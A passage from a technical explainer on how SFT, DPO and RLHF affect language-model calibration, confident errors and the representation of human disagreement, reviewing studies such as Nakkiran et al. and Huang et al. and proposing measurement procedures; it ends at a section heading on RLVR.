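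Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7. On each of these questions, we could multiply the probability of every wording in the largest group by 0.64 and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. This would lower the model's confidence to 0.6 and its expected log loss over the two outcomes (largest group or not) from 1.004 to 0.971 bits. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type, based only on its confidence, can lower its loss.

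The rest of the theory is less certain. It assumes that pretraining makes any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, and this assumption has only partial theoretical support. The theory must also specify when the adjustment is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it must start adjusting at the first token, before it has written an answer. This requires an early estimate of how its answers would divide among the possible meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could turn such estimates into the right token probabilities, but they do not prove that training would produce the circuit.

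The theory leads to three predictions:

1. Base models that answer directly should be semantically calibrated.
2. Preference training and reinforcement learning can break this calibration, because they no longer minimise log loss on the answers.
3. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working first, can break calibration even in a base model. On a hard problem, the model can't tell how its final answers will be distributed until it has done the work.

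The second prediction, that calibration is no longer guaranteed, is weaker than the reward argument. The model could still be calibrated, or it could become underconfident rather than overconfident.

### Testing the predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. The prompts asked for a short answer, a full sentence or chain-of-thought reasoning. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many of the instruction-tuned models were not, and most of these were overconfident.

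Chain-of-thought reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead among the 50 samples. If 30 of 50 samples reach the right answer and the rest give various other answers, for example, confidence is only 0.6. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on a harder set. If a developer changes both the training and the reasoning style between two checkpoints, the two effects may therefore cancel.

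To test the proposed mechanism, the researchers also trained rank-8 LoRA adapters to predict, from the question alone, what share of a base model's answers would have each meaning. Where the adapters predicted this accurately, the base model tended to be well calibrated. This supports the theory, but the test covered only Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on school mathematics, so it doesn't show how general the link is.

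Most of the instruction-tuned models had been through several training stages, so comparing them with base models doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. The best evidence of that effect comes from three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since the base and SFT versions both learned by minimising log loss, but the evidence comes from a single model family.

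The theory also explains overconfidence after too much SFT. Once validation loss starts to rise, the model no longer has the lowest available loss on new questions, so it may not be calibrated on them. The claim that SFT preserves calibration therefore applies only when training stops before validation loss rises.

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data from seven tasks using SFT, DPO or GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm). They measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen label or, for free-form answers, the probability it gave "Yes" when asked if its answer was correct. SFT cut average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable. Some of the gain from SFT probably comes from practice at judging answers, because the training data included the same type of self-assessment question.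 The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that SFT can correct a model's overconfidence on familiar tasks but gives only indirect evidence of how DPO affects a base model.

### Earlier results and missing reports

Researchers noticed that RLHF worsened calibration before they had a theory to explain it. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report documented the effect in 2023. Research at the time focused on single-letter answers, and a study of multiple-choice questions by Zhu and colleagues the same year found that larger base models could be better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such benefit from size when they measured calibration on the meanings of free-form answers. The older results concern models that developers have since replaced, so they are better treated as history than as estimates for a current model.

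Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public documentation of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results for any of them. The detailed evidence therefore comes mainly from open models of modest size.

### Confident errors in five pairs of models

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared base and aligned versions of five models on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted *confident errors*, wrong answers whose token probabilities had a geometric mean of at least 0.95. The table shows the share of confident answers that are wrong, calculated from their counts.

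| Model | Accuracy, base → aligned | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
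| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold after alignment. That count exaggerates the problem, because the aligned models also gave many more confident right answers (4,133 in Mistral-7B, up from 2,378). The share of confident answers that are wrong is a better measure, and it rose from below 4% to between 10% and 26%. A developer who automatically accepts an aligned model's answers when its confidence is at least 0.95 would see roughly that higher error rate on such questions.

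The confidence measure depends on the length of the answer. If the first token of a five-token name has a probability of 0.8 and the other four have a probability of 1, the geometric mean is 0.8^(1/5), or about 0.956, so the answer counts as confident, while a one-token answer with a probability of 0.8 does not.

The paper's tables are inconsistent for some of these models. A breakdown by question set implies that confident errors rose from 63 to 1,630 for Mistral-7B and from 92 to 924 for Qwen3-8B, a tenfold increase for Qwen3-8B instead of 35-fold. The tables also differ on whether accuracy fell. For Mistral-7B, the breakdown shows it rising from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. If accuracy did fall by 10.7 percentage points, the fall could account for up to 0.107 of the 0.281 rise in ECE. Confident errors rose at least about tenfold in every version, so the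 increase seems well supported, but the exact multiples are uncertain.

### Separating the template and the training stages

Huang and colleagues tested whether the chat template was responsible by running three aligned models with and without it.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Aligned, chat template | Aligned, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
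| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the aligned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, and the paper concludes that the changed weights explain most of the overconfidence. But removing the template eliminated 49% of the additional errors in Mistral-7B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama-3-8B, so the template also contributed a lot. The prompts differed too. According to the appendix, the base models received an instruction and two worked examples, while the aligned models received only the question, although the paper calls the base and bare prompts identical. Giving both versions the same examples would be a cleaner control.

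An appendix reports confidence after each training stage of the open Tülu 3 pipeline, which is based on Llama-3.1-8B. Answers stayed about three tokens long at every stage, so the confidence figures are comparable.

| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong | First-token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4.1% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8.0% | 2.82 |
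| After DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 |

SFT caused the largest proportional increase in errors, about fourfold, while DPO added the most in absolute number. RLVR increased errors further. Someone who compared only the base and final models would wrongly attribute the effect of SFT to preference training.

Confident errors changed more in a second pipeline, based on Mistral-7B, from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO, but most of that pattern may come from answer length. The SFT model replied in sentences of about 11 tokens, and variation in wording pulled the average probability below the 0.95 threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, it made 1,473 confident errors, more than the base model's 1,341. The DPO model wrote 29 to 41 tokens on average, so its low first-token entropy may also partly reflect a standard opening. Because of these length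 effects, the Tülu results are better evidence about individual stages.

### Whether confidence still separates right from wrong answers

An overconfident model can still be useful if its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Temperature scaling can then correct the values, as can *isotonic regression*, which uses labelled examples to map confidence to accuracy without reversing the order of any two scores. Neither method can fix scores whose order has become uninformative.

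Huang and colleagues report a more serious kind of damage: the AUROC of semantic entropy for separating right from wrong answers was 0.78 in base models but 0.51, about chance, in aligned ones. They attribute this to aligned models repeating their errors, which semantic entropy can't detect. In ten samples at temperature 0.7, 68.4% of confident errors recurred as the same wrong answer.

This result needs confirmation, because the paper gives the two AUROC values in one sentence, without a breakdown by model. Temperature also matters. At temperature 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy, the persistence of confident errors fell to 44% in Mistral-7B and 50% in Qwen3-8B. Farquhar and colleagues' average AUROC of 0.79 also came from instruction-tuned models, so semantic entropy doesn't always fail after alignment training.

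The choice of test questions could explain some of the disagreement. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.54 in Mistral-7B and 0.52 in Qwen3-8B. Restricting the test to confident answers removes most of the variation that a detector could use. Average token probability still scored 0.66 and 0.72 on these answers, so the probabilities contained some information about correctness.

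Across a wider range of confidence, tuned models often still assign higher confidence to correct answers than to incorrect ones. Xie and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models and found average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81 and ECEs of 0.11 to 0.26. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) found that pretrained Gemini 1.0 models were better calibrated than their instruction-tuned versions, but that isotonic regression brought both close to perfect calibration on TriviaQA.

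Developers need to compare AUROC before and after preference training on the same questions, because a low ECE after recalibration does not show that confidence still tends to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Even if confidence contained no information, isotonic regression would bring ECE near zero by assigning every answer roughly the average accuracy. Rescaling should help if ECE has risen but AUROC is stable. If AUROC has fallen, the team needs another source of confidence or a different training run.

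Some of the missing information may remain inside the network. Huang and colleagues trained simple probes on Mistral-7B's internal activations to separate confident right answers from confident errors. At layer 24 of 32, the AUROC was 0.781 before DPO and 0.786 after ten epochs. DPO therefore seems to have changed how the model converts its internal state into probabilities more than it changed what that state contains.

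### Bounding the preference margin

Huang and colleagues explain the overconfidence with a theorem about DPO. If every comparison of the same two answers has the same winner, the loss keeps falling however large Δ becomes, so training keeps raising the preferred answer's odds. If 20% of judgements go the other way, the loss is lowest at σ(βΔ) = 0.8, as in the earlier example. Inconsistent labels therefore make the optimal Δ finite, though at β = 0.1 it is still extreme.

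The theorem also covers only the pairs in the training data. The test questions were almost entirely absent from the 3,000 training pairs, so the spread of overconfidence to unrelated facts was found by experiment and doesn't follow from the proof. It also didn't happen in every model. In Qwen3-8B, further DPO didn't cause runaway growth in the gap between the top two token scores.

The proposed remedy stops rewarding a pair once its margin is large enough:

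−log σ(min(βΔ, ceiling)), with ceiling = 3.8 × exp(−H/ln V)

H is the reference model's first-token entropy in nats, and V is the vocabulary size. A ceiling of 3.8 means that training stops raising the model's confidence in its prediction of the judges' preference once it reaches 97.8%. If the reference model is uncertain, with an entropy of 3 nats over 32,768 tokens, the ceiling is 2.85, which corresponds to 94.5% confidence.

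Huang and colleagues compared this version with standard DPO over ten epochs, starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Epoch | Confident errors, standard → bounded | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 → 1,591 | 47.6% → 47.6% | 0.282 → 0.279 |
| 8 | 2,409 → 1,559 | 43.8% → 47.6% | 0.391 → 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 → 1,480 | 42.9% → 47.6% | 0.410 → 0.363 |

The bound cut confident errors by 35% at epoch 8 and prevented a loss of accuracy. But the starting model was already aligned and made 1,615 confident errors, so the bound mostly prevented further damage. After one epoch, the difference was only 39 errors.

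ECE also rose under the bounded objective, from 0.279 to 0.363, although the model's accuracy didn't change and it made fewer confident errors. A team that tracked only confident errors would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in ECE. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have risen by about 0.08, presumably among answers that stayed below 0.95.

Simpler changes achieve much of the same benefit. After one epoch, standard DPO made 1,701 confident errors with β = 0.05, 1,630 with β = 0.1 and 1,595 with β = 0.2, so doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 brought it almost level with the bounded version. In a pilot on 2,000 questions, the model made 142 confident errors with a fixed ceiling and 138 with the default entropy-dependent ceiling, too small a difference to show that the more complicated formula helps. Stopping early and trying a larger β are sensible first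 steps, as long as the model still learns the preferences the team wants.

### When calibration improves

*Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) reports the opposite result. On 500 school mathematics problems, ECE was 0.65 for the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and 0.28 for the instruction-tuned version. The paper attributes the improvement to RLHF, but the instruction-tuned version also went through SFT, and the paper reports the result only in one sentence and a figure.

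Higher accuracy alone could produce such a fall in ECE. For a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE is average confidence minus accuracy. If average confidence stayed at 0.95 while accuracy rose from 30% to 67%, ECE would fall from 0.65 to 0.28. Reporting average confidence and accuracy next to ECE would show whether higher accuracy alone explains the fall.

Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated on the same kind of problem. This base model may look so much worse because of how Cataneo defined confidence. Cataneo used token-level probabilities, which had almost no correlation with correctness (r = 0.035). A model can be sure of the next token in a calculation but unsure of the final result. Sampling whole answers and comparing their meanings measures confidence in the final result.

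In aligned models, confidence stated in words can also be better calibrated than token probabilities. Chaudhry and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues that found this for instruction-tuned models, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say it is sometimes true. Models learn to produce statements such as "I am 80% sure" as text, so training can make these statements better calibrated without correcting the token probabilities of the answer.

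Chaudhry and colleagues taught this skill directly. They asked Gemini 1.0 whether each of its answers was true and took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. They corrected these values with isotonic regression, turned them into phrases such as "highly unlikely", attached the phrases to the answers and fine-tuned the model on the result. The phrases were well calibrated on new questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, for both pretrained and instruction-tuned models. The phrases worked best after the answer, where the model could take into account what it had just written. The researchers left out TruthfulQA because the confidence scores there were too poor to use as training targets.

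*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) identifies self-assessment as a source of miscalibration in the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models. It reports that these models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. A developer can test for this bias by placing the same answer first in the model's turn and then in the user's, and asking the model to rate its confidence each time.

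Training can also improve ECE while making stated confidence worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, which AUROC measures. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), standard reinforcement learning on stated confidence lowered ECE and the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and correctness), but it also lowered AUROC. The models produced few distinct confidence values per question.

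### Why overconfidence doesn't show which uncertainty fell

All these studies measure one model at a time. No published study appears to have compared an ensemble's disagreement before and after preference training. Several papers use ensembles during preference training for other purposes. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses LoRA ensembles and dropout to estimate uncertainty about rewards, not answers. *AERO* (2026) uses ensemble disagreement to decide which comparisons need a preference label, and notes that its measures do not come from splitting uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

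*POETS* (2026) measures disagreement between models trained with reinforcement learning, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals mutual information for two equally weighted models. Disagreement increased when the researchers raised the LoRA rank from 16 to 256, and it depended heavily on giving each model a different random weighting of the training samples. A comparison of disagreement before and after preference training would have to keep both settings fixed.

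Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026) come closest in *Soft Specialists*. They trained ten LoRA adapters with DPO and measured the variance in their probabilities of refusing a request. However, they trained the adapters together and sent each example mostly to those that already fit it well, so that they would specialise. If half the judges prefer a refusal and half prefer an answer, the members of an ordinary ensemble might all settle near 50%, which gives high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. Specialised adapters may instead split, with some favouring refusal and others an answer, and the same disagreement between people then counts as epistemic uncertainty. The variance can therefore reflect conflicts in the data, which the method is designed to expose, as well as missing knowledge.

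Without an ensemble, a model's overconfidence doesn't show how its epistemic uncertainty changed. Suppose two models always agree on yes/no questions before DPO. As in the earlier calibration example, DPO raises their confidence from 0.7 to 0.99 on every question, while each stays right 70% of the time. Afterwards, they may still make the same mistakes, or they may make independent ones and disagree on 42% of the questions.

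| Average per question | Before DPO | After, same mistakes | After, independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Each model's ECE | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Average member entropy (bits) | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |

A developer who looked at only one of the models couldn't distinguish the last two columns. The estimated epistemic uncertainty stays at zero in one and rises in the other. It could also fall if a shared reward pushed models that had disagreed towards the same answer, whether or not that answer was right.

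The single-model studies show that individual models' entropy falls, which the decomposition counts as a fall in aleatoric uncertainty. That label is misleading for factual questions, because they have hardly any real aleatoric uncertainty to lose. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors found by Huang and colleagues, and confirmed that 493 were false statements rather than acceptable alternatives. When given a passage or record containing the right answer, Mistral-7B corrected a net 57% of its confident errors. Missing knowledge probably caused many of those errors, so a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should have been high. On open-ended questions, the same fall in entropy could instead mean that the model has lost valid answers.

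To measure the change directly, a team could run SFT five times from the same base model and continue each run through its own DPO stage. The runs need separate SFT checkpoints because mutual information would start at zero with a shared one, as it does for new adapters. The team would then compare mutual information before and after DPO on factual questions, using the same temperature adjustment as for SFT to remove the effect of general sharpening. They would also check the models' answers against the known ones to see whether the models had converged on the truth or on the same mistake.

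## Checking whether the model still represents disagreement and multiple valid answers

A model that moves all its probability to one answer improves on a factual question if that answer is right, but gets worse on questions where people disagree or several answers are valid. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55% of respondents choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that matches these shares has 1.68 bits of entropy, all of it aleatoric, because even perfect knowledge of the population would not reveal what the next respondent will choose.

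Suppose training raises the probability of the answer "the minimum wage" to 99% and splits the rest evenly among the other options. The model now predicts what people say much less accurately. Its expected log loss rises from 1.68 to 3.71 bits, which is worse than the 2 bits it would score by giving each option 25%. Someone who reads the model's answers one at a time will find nothing wrong, since each is an answer many people would give.

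Many prompts have no survey data to compare the model's answers with. For a story or a list of ideas, the best available test is whether the model still produces the whole range of valid answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this coverage from matching a known distribution. For example, a model that gives each of four policies 25% covers every option but makes lower taxes look more popular than they are.

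### How preference training removes the spread

The earlier formula for the best policy under RLHF, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, follows from its objective. Let π₀(y) be the starting probability of answer y, π(y) its new probability and r(y) its reward. The objective is

average of r(y) − β × average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where both averages are over answers drawn from π. The second average is the *KL divergence* from π₀, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. To find the best π, define

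π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

The usual method fits rewards to annotators' comparisons so that the share who prefer A to B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)). If 70% prefer A, the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training then multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.85/β), which is (7/3)^(1/β). A model that starts at 50/50 therefore ends with odds of (7/3)^(1/β) to 1 in favor of A.

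| β | Probability of A | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.003 |

Slocum and colleagues show that DPO has the same optimum and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If every member of an ensemble reached this optimum, the decomposition would show almost no epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty on a question on which people split 70 to 30.

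In the extreme case, minority preferences practically vanish, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call *preference collapse* in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They stress that this can happen even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. Setting β to 1 isn't a general solution, because it reproduces the 70/30 split only if the starting model gives both answers equal probability. A model that starts with 10% on A ends with 21% rather than 70%.

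Both Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues attribute the problem to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward, which the penalty counteracts. The formula supports the second explanation for the loss of spread, because without the penalty even a 51/49 preference for A would put all the probability on A. The penalty causes a different error, which is that the trained model inherits the starting model's bias.

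### Proposed corrections

Raising β preserves more of the spread, but it also holds back everything else that training should change. Slocum and colleagues therefore split the penalty into two parts: a bonus for entropy, with weight α, and a cost for text that the starting model considers unlikely, with weight β. The optimum is then proportional to

π₀(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a model that starts at 50/50 ends at 70/30, and one that starts with 10% on A ends with 65%. In the experiments, the method worked best with α between β and 1, because text quality fell at higher values.

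Noise in the labels may explain part of that fall. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the dataset Slocum and colleagues used, and much of this disagreement is probably random error. If the 30% who chose B misread the answers, a model that strongly favours A is right. A developer needs repeated judgements from the same people to tell careless labels from stable minority views.

Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1, so that the optimal model matches the preference shares regardless of the starting model. When applied to all possible text, the bonus also spread probability over nonsense, and one small model stopped producing readable sentences. A second version gives the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B.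 The reward model only estimates people's preferences, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

An entropy bonus can restore the right shares of valid answers only if the rewards encode those shares. When all valid answers earn the same reward, the bonus pushes the model towards equal shares. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the developer choose the target shares. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, and nine of ten sampled answers are A, the simplest version of the reward gives each A −0.2 and the single B +0.2. Someone must define the categories and shares in advance, and the method can't reward a category that never appears in the sample. The experiments covered choices such as which language to write a solution in, not human opinions.

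Sorensen and colleagues used log loss to fine-tune base models for one epoch on varied human data. Each training example contained many answers from the same person or source. On held-out multiple-choice tasks, the fine-tuned models predicted people's answers better than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other.

### Comparing model uncertainty with human uncertainty

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared 15 base models of 1 to 13 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. They tested whether the models were more uncertain on questions where people were more uncertain. For multiple-choice questions, their main measure of human uncertainty was the entropy of the shares of people who chose each option.

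| Dataset | Questions | Likely reason people differ | Correlation with human uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQA | 8,724 survey questions, such as naming something that protects you from the sun at the beach | Several valid answers | Consistent but very weak |
| CamChoice | 504 reading comprehension questions | Some misread the passage | Sporadic |
| Coane, multiple choice | 421 general knowledge questions, answered by older adults | Some don't know the answer | Clearest of the four, but at most moderate |
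| Coane, open answers | The same questions without options | Some don't know the answer | Almost none |

A fifth test, on MMLU, measured only calibration because that dataset doesn't include the share of people who chose each answer. On the multiple-choice Coane questions, instruction tuning lowered the correlation for nearly every uncertainty measure and worsened calibration for many. Some measures became better calibrated on open answers.

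These results are weaker evidence of lost aleatoric uncertainty than they seem. People disagree about Coane questions mainly because some of them don't know the answer, and a model that has learned the answer need not be uncertain. Only ProtoQA has many valid answers, and its correlation was very weak throughout. The prompt may be partly responsible, since each ProtoQA question followed two worked examples that each had a single right answer, one of them the chemical symbol for gold. The result on open answers is also hard to interpret because Moore and colleagues had to measure human uncertainty by response time, which correlated only sporadically with model uncertainty on the multiple-choice version too.

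The researchers also trained linear probes to predict human uncertainty from each layer's activations. In Gemma 2 9B, the best layer reached a correlation of about 0.6 with the entropy of human answers, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on output probabilities. The network may therefore contain information about human disagreement that its outputs don't reflect. However, only the probes were trained on human data, so a fairer comparison would fit a similar regression to the output measures.

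Correlating entropies also can't show whether a model gives each answer the right share. If training halved the entropy on every question, the correlation would not change. On a question with two possible answers, a model that gives answer A a 30% probability has the same entropy as a population in which 70% choose A.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compares the share of people who gave each answer with the share models predicted, using 20 datasets of human choices and opinions. Across 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed, by up to 40 points on a 100-point scale. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for two options is roughly a 75/25 split. On the most divided questions, the base models did better.

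Hu and colleagues read the base models' shares from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because stated percentages were more accurate for tuned models. The tuned models would therefore probably have scored worse if their shares had also been read from token probabilities. A mediation analysis attributed a gain of 6.46 points to tuning itself, probably through better instruction following, and a loss of 1.74 points to lower entropy.

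### Whether context can bring back the lost views

A model that always gives one view may still be able to give another when asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) separately measures *default collapse*, in which answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, and *in-context steerability*, the ability to adopt a different perspective when prompted to.

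They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, they trained one copy of the model towards each end and tested it on questions left out of training, including all the questions on two topics. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1.

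| Share of held-out questions | Before training | After SFT | After recognition tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives the trained view by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Model follows either view on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Model identifies which answer fits each view | 76% | 11% | 94% |

SFT normally preserves the frequencies in its data, but here the data contained only one view. After training, the model almost always chose that view in multiple-choice questions, even when the prompt asked for the other. The loss was milder when the model answered in its own words. On a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested view, the score for its answers in favour of the opposing view fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Context could still bring back much of the opposing view, even though the model rarely chose it in multiple-choice questions.

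The researchers also varied the strength of the penalty, β, in DPO and RLHF. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so the values below are converted.) With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, default collapse was nearly complete at every setting. Steerability, however, stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05, a difference that default answers alone would not have shown.

With RLHF on Llama-3.1, the trained view was the default on 52% of questions at β = 0.2 and 92% at β = 0.001, the weakest penalty. Flipping the preference labels on a quarter of the training questions made little difference at the weakest penalty (93%), and when 45% were flipped, the slight majority view was still the default on 70% of questions. This fits the prediction that training amplifies majorities. But each question had only one label, so the reward model could learn a general rule favouring the majority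 view, which differs from amplifying a 75/25 split on a single question.

The RLHF figures are also less reliable than the others because many of the trained models put less than half of their probability on the two answer letters, and the comparison between letters ignored the rest. Each configuration was trained only once.

"Recognition tuning", in the last column of the table, trains the model to identify which of two answers matches a described view. It restored steerability while mostly keeping the trained default, so SFT had not permanently erased the other view. Some of the gain may come from practice at a similar task, because the recognition prompts closely resemble the steering prompts. On political questions from Pew surveys, SFT lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%, so the two abilities don't always decline together. Recognition tuning then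 raised steerability to 66%.

Released models show a weaker version of the loss caused by deliberately one-sided training. Sorensen and colleagues gave base and instruction-tuned models examples of a person's answers, or draws from an unfamiliar distribution, and had them predict the next one. The tuned models were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On general capability tests, where examples only help the model use knowledge it already has, the tuned models did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2.

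### When users want one answer

Most users don't want an assistant whose advice changes each time they ask. A company may want every customer to get the same reply, and few developers want a model to endorse a conspiracy theory 10% of the time because 10% of people believe it. On this view, alignment training is supposed to narrow the range of answers a model gives by default.

A model can answer consistently even if its distribution hasn't collapsed. If it assigns 70% to answer A and 30% to answer B, it will always answer A when the software picks the most likely option. Dierking and colleagues found that a model with a trained default can also remain steerable after recognition tuning. They describe a narrow default as a reasonable fallback that context should be able to override. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat until the context shows that the user is vegan.

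This reply makes a convincing case that a model can be steered toward different answers, but steerability alone doesn't reveal how many people hold each one. A model may argue well for either side and still be unable to estimate that 70% of people take the first. A developer can ask the model to estimate these shares, but results so far are modest. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming equal shares and 100 is a perfect match. Newer models may do better. A narrow range of default answers is acceptable if users want consistency, but the model's token probabilities are then not a reliable measure of human disagreement.

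### A test with known answer shares

The following procedure checks both the default and what remains recoverable.

1. Choose questions for which many people's answers are known, and group them by human entropy. With 100 respondents, a 70% share has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so small differences from the model mean little. Keep opinions and questions with several valid answers separate from factual questions that some people got wrong.
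2. Run the checkpoints from before and after each training stage on the same bare prompts, then repeat with the chat template. Show the options in every order, or in a balanced sample of orders, and average the results.
3. Record the probability of each option at temperature 1 without truncation. Report the total probability on the options before rescaling it to one. For open questions, sample many answers and group them by meaning.
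4. Ask separately what percentage of the surveyed population chose each option.
5. Ask the model to answer from each perspective in turn, both by choosing an option and in its own words.

To compare the shares, add up the absolute differences between the model and the population and halve the total. This is the *total variation distance*. In the inequality example, the model with 99% on the minimum wage is 0.44 away from the survey, while equal shares are only 0.30 away. A score in the style of Hu and colleagues is 100 × (1 − 0.44/0.30), or −47, so the collapsed model does worse than no information. (Their benchmark divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people split evenly.)

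The distance should be computed for each question before averaging. Suppose people split 70/30 on every question, and a model answers A with certainty on 70% of the questions and B with certainty on the rest. Its pooled answers match the population exactly, but its average distance per question is 0.42. Dierking and colleagues propose a training method that matches only the pooled distribution. This may suit a developer who wants varied views across conversations, but it doesn't give the model the right uncertainty about any one question.

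| Default probabilities | Estimated shares | Follows each view on request | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the population | Close | Yes | The model still represents the disagreement |
| Concentrated | Close | Yes | Consistent default, recoverable distribution |
| Concentrated | Wrong | Yes | The views remain available, but not how common they are |
| Concentrated | Wrong | No | Prompting can't recover the disagreement |

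These interpretations apply to a change between checkpoints only if the earlier checkpoint passed the same test, since a base model may never have represented the shares. In the last case, the team can run a short round of recognition tuning on a copy of the checkpoint to see whether further training restores the missing views. If it does, the team can add that step or strengthen the penalty. If not, the team can return to the checkpoint from before the views disappeared and train on more varied answers.

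## Reading entropy and confidence during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and programming problems. During a run, developers usually log the model's average token entropy, which researchers call *policy entropy*. It tends to fall early and steeply. The fall may mean that the model makes fewer errors, that it has settled on one wording, or that it has stopped trying different ways to solve a problem.

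### One training step

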